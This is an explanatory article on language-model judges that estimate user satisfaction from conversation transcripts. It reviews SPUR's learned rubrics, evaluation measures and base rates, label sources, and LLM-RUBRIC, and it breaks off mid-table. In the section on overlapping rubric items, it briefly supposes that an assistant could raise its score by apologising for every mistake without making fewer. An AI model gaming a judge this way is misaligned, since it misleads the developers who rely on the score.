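# Language-model judges that estimate user satisfaction from conversation transcripts

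## What a satisfaction judge estimates

A satisfaction judge reads the transcript of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and estimates how satisfied the person was. The judge is either a language model or a smaller model trained on a language model's output. It outputs a label (SAT for "satisfied" or DSAT for "dissatisfied") or a score, usually from 1 to 5.

A judge that works from the text alone has to give the same estimate for a satisfied user and a dissatisfied one if their transcripts are identical. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to stop a spreadsheet from turning part numbers such as 03-04 into dates. The assistant recommends formatting the column as text, but she replies that the dates come back every time she opens the file. The assistant then describes a five-step import procedure, and she writes "ok thanks". The transcript is the same whether she followed the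 steps and fixed the problem or stopped reading at step two and decided to retype the numbers by hand.

The alternative to estimating satisfaction is to ask users, but few answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who leave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can themselves lower satisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use chat logs because direct questions can disrupt the conversation. Usage statistics are a poor substitute. As *BoRP* (2026) points out, a long session can mean immersion or confusion, and figures on whether users come back arrive too late to guide quick changes to a product. Paid readers could rate transcripts by hand, but not as many as a company needs for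 an A/B test, where it gives two versions of its assistant to different groups of users and looks for a difference that may be small.

Researchers were estimating user satisfaction long before today's assistants. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to predict the satisfaction that users of spoken dialogue systems reported in surveys. They used linear regression to weight the system's success at the task and the effort the dialogue required, as reflected in measures such as its length and the number of repairs. The fitted model could then estimate satisfaction without new ratings. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the method could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users, and *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as by then mostly a reference point for newer techniques. Schmitt and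 Ultes had meanwhile proposed Interaction Quality, which uses ratings from experts instead of users. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, then published 6,800 dialogues with satisfaction ratings by hired annotators, which became a common test set. Neural estimators of those years learned from the order of requests and answers, or from how satisfaction changes across turns. Partly because these estimators gave little insight into the reasons for their scores, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed SPUR, a method in which a language model writes its own scoring criteria from labelled conversations. Differences between groups of users remain a problem. According to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation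 in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), estimators often model all users jointly, which tends to suppress the preferences of minorities.

### Satisfaction and its neighbours

Several other quantities resemble satisfaction closely enough that researchers sometimes measure one and report the other.

Satisfaction depends on the particular user, whereas a competent reader can grade a reply's quality without knowing who asked. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, give the example of a concise recommendation that suits a user who likes direct answers but disappoints one who expected detailed steps. Quality and satisfaction are easy to confuse in practice. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) based its measure of "human satisfaction" partly on a language model's scores for replies,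 using criteria from WildBench, a benchmark of reply quality, and partly on a manual check for thanks and complaints in the user's next message.

Walker and colleagues treat task success, or whether the job got done, as only one contributor to satisfaction. In the invented data they use to illustrate their method, one user conveys and obtains exactly the right train information but needs 46 utterances to do it, 30 of them repairs, and gives the lowest rating on the scale. A user could also leave happy with a wrong answer that he never checks.

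Sentiment is the emotional tone of what the user writes, which can differ from their satisfaction with the reply. Someone who wants help with a furious letter to a landlord will type angry sentences but may be delighted with the draft. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) distinguish satisfaction from sentiment because they take satisfaction to depend on whether the reply met the user's needs, goals or preferences.

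A person who prefers one reply to another may think neither is good enough. Reward models, which developers use to train assistants to give replies that people prefer, learn from such preferences. Lin and colleagues found that a ready-made reward model did poorly as a satisfaction judge, and they explain that such models do not learn from the perspective of the user who was in the conversation.

### Where the labels come from

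To build or test a judge, a researcher needs conversations for which someone has already rated the user's satisfaction, and who gave the rating matters a great deal.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes directly from the user and takes one click. Lin and colleagues define the judge's task as predicting, from a conversation, the "like" or "dislike" that the user gave. But only a few users choose to click, and they may not be representative of the rest. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites work that found thumbs and short comments noisy, sparse and skewed toward coarse acceptance or rejection.

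A score from 1 to 5 gives more detail, if users provide one. The ratings Wang and colleagues use came from 115 paid participants, all native speakers of Chinese, who planned recipes, gifts, trips and learning in 1,833 conversations and scored 8,060 assistant replies. A 1 meant "very dissatisfied and not helpful", a 3 meant neutral, with some inspiration but too little detail, and a 5 meant that no better response was obvious. The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as satisfied (6,799 turns) and lower scores as DSAT (1,261 turns, or about 16%), which groups neutral ratings with very dissatisfied ones. Participants rated the replies after the conversation had ended, so its outcome may have influenced their scores for early replies.

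Outside ratings come from people who only read the transcript. Sun and colleagues hired 40 annotators and had at least three of them rate each item on a five-point scale, where 1 means that the system fails to understand and fulfil the request and 5 means that it does both completely and efficiently. A system that satisfies the request but adds unrequested information or takes extra turns gets a 4. The scale roughly measures task success, with a deduction for wasted effort. An annotator who follows it will score the spreadsheet conversation on whether the import procedure answers the question, with little regard for what the user felt. A judge that reproduces such ratings well predicts what readers think of the exchange, which may differ from what users think.

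Labels can also apply either to one assistant reply (turn-level) or to the whole conversation (conversation-level). In the spreadsheet example, the first reply failed, since the user came back to complain, and a single label for the conversation would hide that. Wang and colleagues argue for turn-level judgement because a few key turns may dominate the user's final experience, and a conversation-level score doesn't show which ones. Researchers can convert between the levels, as Lin and colleagues did when they merged the turn ratings by Sun's annotators into one label per conversation, but they need a rule for how much each turn counts.

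### Detection and prediction

The difficulty of a satisfaction judge's task can vary greatly depending on where the transcript ends. In detection, the transcript includes what the user said after the reply being judged. In prediction, it ends with the reply, and the judge has to estimate how the user will react to it.

For the first reply in the spreadsheet conversation, detection is easy because the user reports that the dates came back. Prediction is harder because formatting the column as text is sensible advice, and only the user knows that it doesn't work on her file. For the last reply, the only evidence for detection is "ok thanks", which is weak. When a user leaves without responding to the final reply, any estimate for that reply is a prediction, even if the judge was designed for detection.

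The datasets also differ in whether raters saw the user's reaction. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to rate satisfaction from the dialogue before the user's next sentence, and they list three earlier collections (of bus, film and booking dialogues) whose raters had seen that sentence. The judge built by Wang and colleagues also has to predict satisfaction without a reaction, because they want to score replies from new models that no user has seen. Detecting satisfaction from the user's reaction is enough for a company that wants to monitor past conversations. A judge's good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence that it will do well on the other.

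### Measures and their base rates

In most collections, most users are satisfied, or at least not dissatisfied, which makes the most familiar measure misleading. The table uses an example of 100 conversations, 15 of which are DSAT. It compares two judges that ignore the transcript with an invented one that flags 20 conversations as dissatisfied and is right about 9.

| | Always "satisfied" | Always "dissatisfied" | Flags 20, right on 9 |
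|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users found, of 15 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Satisfied users wrongly flagged, of 85 | 0 | 85 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 15% | 83% |
| Precision for DSAT | none flagged | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Recall for DSAT | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 for DSAT | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The judge that labels every user "satisfied" identifies no dissatisfied users, yet its 85% accuracy is higher than that of the judge that identifies nine. A label's base rate is the share of cases that carry it, and every measure below needs to be compared with the score that guessing would get at that rate.

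Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are DSAT, and recall is the share of DSAT conversations that the judge flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Flagging everything without reading the transcripts gives an F1 of 0.26 in the table and would give 0.27 on the ratings that Wang and colleagues describe. A judge with an F1 of 0.25 for dissatisfied turns on those ratings is therefore no better than flagging every turn.

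Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each label in proportion to how common the label is. Lin and colleagues report it because their data are unbalanced, but the weighting makes the score depend mostly on the larger class, which is how the judge that finds no dissatisfied users reaches 0.78. A weighted F1 in the 0.70s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of dissatisfied users. The F1 for DSAT alone is more useful when the goal is to find them.

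Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If P(A) is the share of cases on which two sources agree and P(E) the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the last column of the table P(A) is 0.83. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.20 for DSAT plus 0.85 × 0.80 for SAT, or 0.71, and kappa comes out at 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41. The estimate of chance matters more than one might expect. Walker and colleagues, who used kappa to measure task success, estimate P(E) from the correct answers alone, and by that version the judge that always says "satisfied" would also score 0.41. The table uses the commoner version, which takes in the judge's own habits and gives that judge nothing.

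Kappa is also the usual measure of agreement between human raters. Sun and colleagues report a value of 0.574 for Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, after removing the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others. A correction for chance was necessary because about 83% of their turn ratings are a 3. Two raters who drew scores at random from that distribution would agree about 70% of the time, and a judge that gave every turn a 3 would match the published rating on about five turns out of six.

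For scores from 1 to 5, the simplest measure is correlation. Pearson correlation is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the user's, and 0 when there is no linear relation, as with random guessing on average. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of scores. Neither detects a judge that is consistently too generous. If a user scores three replies 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, even though two of the replies are DSAT by the user's scores and only one is by the judge's.

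Quadratic weighted kappa does fall when a judge is too generous. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 5 adds sixteen times the penalty of missing by one point. It then compares the total penalty with what chance would produce from the same two sets of scores. The generous judge gets 0.57. A judge that gives everybody the same score gets 0, however common that score is.

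The remaining measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits judges that rank conversations by how likely the user seems to be dissatisfied, without a fixed threshold. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking one conversation at a time. The area is larger when the judge ranks dissatisfied users near the top. A random ranking has an expected precision equal to the base rate at every cut-off, so its expected area is also the base rate, not one half as it would be under a ROC curve.

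### How much the user's reaction adds

Saito and colleagues use this last measure in one of the few direct comparisons of judging with and without the user's reaction. Their data are 824 user messages from 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The 17.8% of messages that directly follow such a reply count as dissatisfied. Some models received only the assistant's reply and had to predict dissatisfaction from it, while others received only the user's next message.

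With no worked examples, GPT-5.1 achieved an area under the curve of 20.3% from the assistant's reply and 25.9% from the user's reaction to it, compared with 17.8% for guessing. Adding two examples to the prompt widened the gap slightly, changing the scores to 18.9% and 26.1%. Small models trained on the labels did better overall, reaching about 33%, and performed about equally well with either text. Six of eight methods that look for unusual messages instead of learning the labels did better with the reply than with the user's reaction.

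Oddly, when GPT-5.1 received the reply and the reaction together, as a judge normally would, its area fell to about 20%, barely above guessing. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified ordinary changes of topic as displeasure, and give an example in which it labeled a user who pasted in an unrelated line of code as dissatisfied.

These numbers are tentative because each test portion held only about 45 dissatisfied messages, and scores often varied by several points between random splits. The comparison also probably understates how well prediction can work, since the reply-only models did not see the user's original request, which any sensible attempt at prediction would include. Still, detection's advantage was smaller and less reliable here than the spreadsheet user's complaint would suggest, and even the best method scored less than twice as high as a random ranking.

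## Learning a rubric from labelled conversations

The simplest satisfaction judge is a language model asked whether the user in a transcript was satisfied. It has to rely on general assumptions about how satisfied people write, which may not fit the users of a particular product. Adding two labelled conversations to the prompt may not help much, since they cover only a few of the ways people show pleasure or annoyance. SPUR (Lin et al., 2024) starts from dozens or hundreds of labelled conversations. GPT-4 uses them to write a rubric of twenty criteria, then applies the rubric to unlabelled conversations.

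Lin and colleagues express the idea as an approximation:

P(y | C) ≈ P(y | S(C), D(C)).

C is the conversation, y is its satisfaction label, and S(C) and D(C) are the patterns of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from a limited list that appear in C. If the approximation holds, someone who knows only which listed patterns occur in a conversation can estimate its label about as well as someone who reads the whole transcript. Whether it holds depends on the list, so most of the work in SPUR goes into writing the list.

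### From thumbs to twenty criteria

GPT-4 first receives a conversation and the user's thumbs-up rating, and must summarise how the user expressed satisfaction. It can give up to three reasons, which must come from the transcript and not overlap, or answer NONE if nothing the user wrote expresses satisfaction. Conversations with a thumbs-down go through the same prompt with "dissatisfaction" in place of "satisfaction".

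GPT-4 is given the label before it looks for evidence, so it can easily find some that fits. Suppose the spreadsheet user had clicked the thumbs-up after her "ok thanks". GPT-4 might report that she thanked the assistant and accepted the import procedure without objecting. If she had clicked the thumbs-down, it might report that the first fix failed and that she had to raise the same problem twice. Both reports are true of the transcript, so the click determines which one enters the rubric, and nobody checks whether the reasons GPT-4 found are why the user clicked.

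SPUR then condenses the reasons, many of which make much the same point in different words. They did not all fit in GPT-4's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, so SPUR processes them in batches of 100. GPT-4 reads the first batch and writes a rubric of ten items. It then reads each later batch together with the current ten items and writes a new set of ten. The set written after the last batch is the final rubric. SPUR does this separately for the satisfaction and dissatisfaction reasons, which gives ten SAT items and ten DSAT items.

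The 400 training conversations yield at most three reasons each, or 1,200 in total, which makes about a dozen batches for the two rubrics together. The earliest batches influence the result only through a ten-line summary that GPT-4 has rewritten several times, so a different order could produce a different rubric. GPT-4 also never compares liked conversations with disliked ones at this stage, so it keeps what is common among liked conversations even if it is just as common among disliked ones.

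These are the items that Lin and colleagues obtained for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant.

| SAT items | DSAT items |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | Repetition |
| Positive Feedback | Errors |
| Engagement | Negative Feedback |
| Follow-up | Topic Switch |
| No Frustration | Lack Visualization |
| Suggestion Acceptance | No Engagement |
| Personal Details | Irrelevant Information |
| Task Request | Complex Answer |
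| Correction | Sudden End |
| Learning | Lack Diversity |

Each name has a description of about a sentence. Repetition applies when the user "repeats their query or request multiple times", and Topic Switch when the user "changes their topic or query abruptly". Follow-up applies when the user asks further questions that show curiosity. Task Request applies when the user asks for specific tasks that suit the assistant's abilities, which presumably happens in many conversations whether or not the user is satisfied.

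The rubric for MWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, is more specific. It includes Booking Confirmation, where the user confirms the details with a positive expression, and False Confirmation, where the assistant's confirmation is wrong. A developer can learn more from the scores on individual items than from an overall score. Inaccurate information accounted for a larger part of the dissatisfaction on Copilot than on the booking system, whose users more often had to ask for details that the assistant should have volunteered, or settle for an option they liked less. The differences also matter for accuracy, since the Copilot rubric did worse on the other collections than rubrics learned from their own conversations.

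### Scoring a conversation

To score a new conversation, GPT-4 receives the transcript and both rubrics in one prompt. For each item it answers yes or no. A "no" scores 0. For a "yes" it adds a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the pattern is to affect the user's overall satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The conversation's score is then

R = (sum of the ten SAT scores) − (sum of the ten DSAT scores),

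which can run from −100 to 100.

The Copilot rubric might score the spreadsheet conversation as follows. The scores are invented, and the 14 items missing from the table each get a "no" and a 0.

| Item | Evidence in the transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (SAT) | She writes "ok thanks" | 4 |
| Suggestion Acceptance (SAT) | She doesn't object to the import procedure | 5 |
| No Frustration (SAT) | She never sounds annoyed | 5 |
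| Task Request (SAT) | She asks for help with a specific task | 3 |
| Repetition (DSAT) | She raises the same problem twice | 4 |
| Errors (DSAT) | She reports that the first fix failed, and the assistant doesn't apologise | 6 |

The SAT scores add up to 17 and the DSAT scores to 10, so R is 7. Lin and colleagues list no cut-off among their settings, but with the obvious choice of zero, the judge would label her satisfied. R is still 7 even if she gave up at step two of the import procedure.

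GPT-4 rates the importance of each item separately for each conversation. The training labels determine which items are in the rubric but do not directly affect the scores, and the formula weights all twenty items equally. A method that fitted the weights to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn, for example, that Task Request is a weak predictor of satisfaction, but it would need more labels to do so reliably.

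### Results in 2024

Lin and colleagues compared SPUR with seven alternatives, all of them from before 2024 or built on GPT-4. Three were GPT-4 prompts without a learned rubric. One gave only basic instructions (zero-shot), one added two labelled examples (few-shot), and one used a fixed list of criteria for response quality. Another three used neural text representations. The simplest was a linear regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other two, USDA and ASAP, were neural estimators from the years just before SPUR. The seventh was a ready-made reward model.

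The table gives their weighted F1 scores, multiplied by 100. MWOZ and SGD contain dialogues about bookings and similar requests, and ReDial contains dialogues about film recommendations. The final row, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score a judge would get by labelling every user "satisfied".

| Judge | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
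| Zero-shot prompt | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Few-shot prompt | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Fixed quality criteria | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| Linear regression | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| USDA | 47.3 | 35.3 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| ASAP | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Always "satisfied" | unknown | 35.2 | 53.8 | 49.9 |

SPUR scored highest on all four collections. It beat the zero-shot prompt by 9.3 points on ReDial but by only 0.7 on SGD, a gap that could easily be chance with about 1,300 test conversations. On Copilot, it beat linear regression, which needs almost no compute, by 2.1 points. The Copilot test set had about 40,000 conversations, but SPUR learned its rubric from only about 400, and a different 400 might have produced a somewhat better or worse one. It would help to know how much the results varied between runs, but the paper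 states in one place that the scores are averages of five runs and in another that every experiment ran once.

Several of the competitors were weak. On ReDial, five of the seven scored below a judge that labels everyone satisfied. The linear regression labelled only 24% of MWOZ conversations correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to the small training sets (about 60 to 80 conversations per collection), but a shortage of data would not normally push a classifier that far below chance. The reward model's result on Copilot contains an error, because the reported weighted F1 is higher than 47.8, the average of its precision (43.6) and recall (52.0), and a weighted F1 cannot exceed that average.

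The last row leaves out neutral conversations, because SPUR outputs only SAT or DSAT. Including them would lower the row's figures by about 3 to 9 points. The test also appears to have excluded them. On ReDial, the fixed-criteria prompt's precision, recall and F1 were 40.6, 63.6 and 49.5. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would get nearly the same scores (40.9, 64.0 and 49.9) if neutral conversations were excluded.

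SPUR clearly did better than that, but its advantage looks smaller when measured by accuracy, which Lin and colleagues report as weighted recall because the two are equal. SPUR labelled 61.6% of MWOZ conversations correctly, 74.1% of SGD and 68.7% of ReDial. Always answering "satisfied" would have been correct for 51.7%, 67.0% and 64.0%, so the gains are about 10, 7 and 5 percentage points.

The paper gives no label counts for Copilot, the most important of the four datasets because its labels come from users. If 83% of the rated conversations had a thumbs-up, a judge that always answered "satisfied" would also reach a weighted F1 of 75.4. The real share was probably lower. ASAP and the fixed-criteria prompt both had an accuracy of about 70% and a weighted F1 of about 58 on Copilot, roughly what a judge would get by always choosing a label that covers 70% of cases. If that was the share,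 SPUR's accuracy of 77.2% was about seven points higher than that of a judge that always answered "satisfied".

These numbers come from GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how much a learned rubric would improve a current model. A better model might need less guidance, or it might apply the same guidance more consistently. Lin and colleagues did not try SPUR with smaller models because smaller models struggled to score each item accurately.

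### More labels and cheaper judges

A company with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not need a method designed for a few hundred. In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues took 100,000 Copilot conversations, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained on between 400 and 90,000 of the rest. SPUR did best when labels were scarce, but a combined model overtook it when there were more. The combined model is a linear regression that predicts the ratings from the conversation's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and SPUR's twenty item scores. It also did better than the same regression without the rubric scores. The comparison with SPUR is less reliable above 10,000 training conversations, because retraining SPUR on more than that cost too much and its earlier result was carried forward.

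SPUR starts from the approximation that twenty items capture everything relevant in a conversation. Adding an embedding of the whole text helped, which suggests that the items miss something, although part of the gain may come from fitting the items' weights to the labels, which SPUR alone doesn't do. The embeddings also missed something that the items caught.

Cost is a problem for scoring as well as for training. By early 2024, Copilot had had more than five billion conversations, far too many to run through GPT-4. Lin and colleagues therefore tried distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. They did this separately for two of the twenty rubric items, Gratitude and Negative Feedback. GPT-4 labelled whether each conversation in a set showed the pattern, and a logistic regression learned to predict those labels from the embeddings. For both items, the classifier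 matched GPT-4's labels better than a ready-made sentiment classifier did.

The researchers then ran the two classifiers on live conversations for a week and found that they detected proportionately more complaints than thumbs ratings did. But the test of distillation used GPT-4's answers as the standard, so a classifier that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces GPT-4's mistakes, such as reading sarcastic thanks as gratitude. Gratitude and Negative Feedback are also among the easiest items to recognise from the wording. Lack Diversity, which requires judging whether a user "expects" a more humorous reply, would be harder to learn from an embedding. Lin and colleagues call for a thorough study of how robust the approach is.

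### Silence, overlap and contradiction

The No Frustration item applies when the user "does not express any negative emotion toward the AI agent's responses", so anyone who says nothing about the responses satisfies it. With the scores from the example above, a user who asks one question, reads the answer and closes the window would get 5 for No Frustration and 3 for Task Request, even if the answer was useless. This total of 8 is higher than that of the spreadsheet user, who said thanks. The item also appears in the MWOZ rubric, so it isn't specific to one collection.

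Such an item could emerge because GPT-4 has to find reasons in conversations that it knows the user liked, and when the user wrote nothing warm, the absence of complaints is the best reason available. The item may even predict thumbs ratings correctly. Among users who click, those who dislike a reply may tend to complain in writing too, which would make the absence of a complaint evidence of satisfaction. The item becomes a problem when a company applies the rubric to everyone else, because most of those users neither click nor comment.

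*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how many conversations this affects. The researchers, several of whom had worked on SPUR, adapted its rubric to single user messages, with nine SAT and nine DSAT items and no equivalent of No Frustration. They applied it to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found a signal in only about 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations. In the rest, a rubric that includes No Frustration would mostly be scoring the absence of a signal. Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *RUBICON*, likewise expect SPUR to be less effective in conversations without compliments, rephrased questions or similar user signals.

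A user's silence can also lower the assistant's score. The DSAT item No Engagement applies when the user ignores the assistant's questions or suggestions. If the assistant had ended its reply to the silent user with "Would you like an example?", his leaving without an answer could trigger No Engagement and cancel the points from No Frustration. The score would then depend on whether the assistant habitually ends its replies with an offer.

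Other items overlap. A user who writes "Great, thank you!" can score for both Gratitude and Positive Feedback. A rude remark triggers Negative Feedback and removes the points for No Frustration, so one sentence can change the total by up to 20 points. GPT-4 had instructions to make the items within each rubric mutually exclusive, but it wrote the two rubrics separately, and some items in one are opposites of items in the other.

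Some items even score the same behaviour in opposite directions. Engagement rewards a conversation that covers several topics, while Topic Switch penalises an abrupt change of topic. Correction is a SAT item for users who politely correct the assistant, and Errors is a DSAT item for users who point out a mistake and get no acknowledgment or apology. The spreadsheet user's report that the dates came back could fall under either. If the judge added 5 points for a polite correction instead of subtracting 6 for an error, her total would rise from 7 to 18. An assistant could also improve its score on Errors by apologising for every mistake, without making fewer of them.

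Lin and colleagues checked the Copilot items against the thumbs and found that, on average, every SAT item scored higher in liked conversations and every DSAT item higher in disliked ones. They describe all twenty differences as significant, though in a large enough collection even a tiny difference is significant. The results show that the items carry some information about the thumbs, but not that each item adds anything to the others. Biyani and colleagues criticise SPUR for merging the items from each batch without evaluating how well the final rubric works. Their own method generates a larger pool of items and keeps those that best separate good conversations from bad ones. On 100 conversations about debugging, the gap between the scores of positive and negative conversations was nine times larger with their items than with SPUR's. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and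 100 conversations is a small sample, but selecting items by how well they work is a sensible remedy for overlap between items.

Biyani and colleagues also found that language models were "inconsistent and biased" when giving numerical ratings to statements about a conversation. They instead had the model choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then converted the answer to a number. In SPUR, an inconsistent rating directly changes the total. If GPT-4 had rated Errors at 9 and Repetition at 8 in the example, which would be no less reasonable than 6 and 4, the spreadsheet user's total would have been zero.

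### What the judge should read

The scoring prompt has GPT-4 evaluate the user's messages and disregard the assistant's replies "except to put the user's response in context". This fits the aim of estimating how the user felt rather than how good the replies were. But many of the rubric items describe what the assistant did. Complex Answer applies when the user gets a long reply that "may be overwhelming, confusing, or too technical", and Irrelevant Information applies when the reply is generic or misses the user's needs. In the MWOZ rubric, Request Fulfillment applies when the assistant provides relevant and helpful information.

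A judge can handle such an item in two ways. It can follow the prompt strictly and answer "yes" only if the user complains that the reply was too complex, in which case the item adds little to Negative Feedback. Or it can follow the item's own wording and decide for itself whether the reply was too complex for this user. It then grades the quality of the reply and infers the user's satisfaction from that grade. In the spreadsheet conversation, the five-step import procedure might well count as a Complex Answer. A score of 8 for that item would lower the total from 7 to −1 and change the label to "dissatisfied", even though the user's messages would be the same.

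Both ways of reading the items are defensible. When the user is silent, the reply may be the best evidence available. But a strict judge and a lenient one perform different tasks, and the score does not show which task GPT-4 performed in a given conversation. Neither judge can apply some items, such as Lack Visualization, which requires knowing that the user expected an image.

### Whose labels, and which conversations

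The Copilot labels are thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the users themselves, while the labels for MWOZ, SGD and ReDial come from outside annotators whom Sun and colleagues hired. Only the Copilot result therefore tests SPUR against users' own judgments, and it covers only users who chose to give a rating.

SPUR also needs one label per conversation, whereas the annotators had rated each turn. Lin and colleagues converted the ratings as follows:

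- A conversation with only SAT and neutral turns counts as SAT.
- A conversation with only DSAT and neutral turns counts as DSAT.
- A conversation with only neutral turns counts as neutral.
- If a conversation has both SAT and DSAT turns, it ends where the first contradiction occurs. The researchers discard the rest and use the first label that isn't neutral.

The last rule removes the most difficult part of the task. Suppose the spreadsheet conversation were in one of these collections, with a DSAT rating for the first reply and a SAT rating for the second. The converted version would stop before the import procedure could affect the label, so the whole conversation would count as DSAT. A judge would never have to decide whether the later success made up for the earlier failure. Similarly, a conversation that began well and then went wrong would count as SAT. Real users weigh good and bad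 replies when they form an overall opinion, and the results on these collections don't show whether SPUR can estimate how they do it.

One turn can also determine the label of a long conversation. A dialogue with nine neutral turns and one slightly better turn counts as SAT, as does one in which every turn went well. Only 71 of the 1,155 MWOZ conversations were labelled neutral. The rules therefore produce labels that look more decisive than the underlying ratings, and they probably make the conversations easier to classify by removing contradictory evidence from the transcripts. The published counts are for the converted data, so a reader can't tell how many conversations had their endings removed.

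### SPUR in later work

Other researchers soon began to use SPUR's score as a measurement. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of how the match between a user's expertise and the assistant's affects the user's experience, uses the −100 to 100 score as one of its three outcomes and cites the original paper as validation for the score. But Lin and colleagues mostly validated the sorting of conversations into satisfied and dissatisfied. They did not test whether a user with a score of 40 is more satisfied than one with a score of 20, so a difference of a few points between two groups is hard to interpret. The score can also rise because a longer conversation gives more items a chance to apply.

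SPUR has had mixed results as a baseline. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used it to classify single user messages as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. Its F1, averaged equally over the three classes, was 36.4 on MWOZ, 32.1 on SGD and 42.3 on ReDial, compared with 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9 for their own method. They acknowledge that the test put SPUR at a disadvantage, because its rubric describes whole conversations, and they had to add a neutral band around zero to get a third label from it. In 2026 Wang and colleagues found that a SPUR-style judge identified dissatisfied turns better than four other language-model judges that had no information about the individual user, but followed the users' 1–5 scores less closely than any of them.

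Both tests, like SPUR itself, used one rubric for all users of a system. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, has a language model write a separate rubric for each person from 50 replies that the person rated from 1 to 5. The model also sees how the person reacted to each reply. It has to work out what a correction, a change of direction or a cooler tone means from this user, and what separates a 4 from a 5 for them. Requirements that practically every user shares go in a separate part of the rubric. With such rubrics, a judge could take into account that one user writes "ok thanks" after every reply and another only when the problem is solved, but each user would first have to rate 50 replies.

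## Other ways to build an estimator

SPUR uses labelled conversations to write a rubric, but not to weight its items. Some other methods fit weights to the labels, some test each criterion before keeping it, and some use no written criteria. Putting more labelled examples in the judge's prompt is simpler, but may help little. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gave language-model judges zero, three or six examples, and the judges remained unreliable at predicting users' satisfaction. The paper suggests training a model on real users' ratings instead.

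### Learning how each rater decides

Two raters may score the same conversation differently because they want different things from an assistant, or because one never gives top marks. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the score a particular rater would give.

Before the network runs, GPT-3.5 answers nine multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote. Four are about the assistant's sources, such as whether its claims have citations and whether the citations support them. Four more cover naturalness, redundancy, length and the number of turns. The last is about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, which is also what the network has to predict. The method keeps the probability that GPT-3.5 gives to each possible answer. If the probabilities for satisfaction scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected score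 is 2.9.

All these probabilities together form a list x. To predict how rater a would answer question i, the network computes

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

probabilities for rater a = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂]).

W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ hold weights that all raters share, and the matrices with a superscript a hold corrections for one rater. [1; x] is the list x with a constant 1 added, σ is a nonlinear function, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. The estimate is the mean of the predicted distribution. The network trains first on the raters' answers to all nine questions, then on satisfaction alone.

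Suppose GPT-3.5 gives the spreadsheet conversation the satisfaction probabilities above and answers that the five-step import procedure could have been shorter. For a rater who values brevity, the network might change the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for an estimate of 2.2. For a rater who likes detail but rarely gives a 4, it might change them to 0.05, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.1, for an estimate of 2.75.

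For training data, language models wrote both sides of 250 conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three professional annotators from a pool of 24 rated each conversation. For the satisfaction question, they had to imagine that they were the user. The resulting 741 ratings therefore record how satisfied outsiders thought a fictional user would be.

For the final test, 13 of the same annotators held 223 conversations with live systems and rated the conversations themselves. Those are users' own ratings, but a website assigned the topics, so the annotators probably did not need the answers. Before rating, they also read the search results available to the assistant, which could reveal flaws an ordinary user would miss.

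The table shows the Pearson correlation and the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

| Estimate | Error, synthetic | Error, live | Correlation, live |
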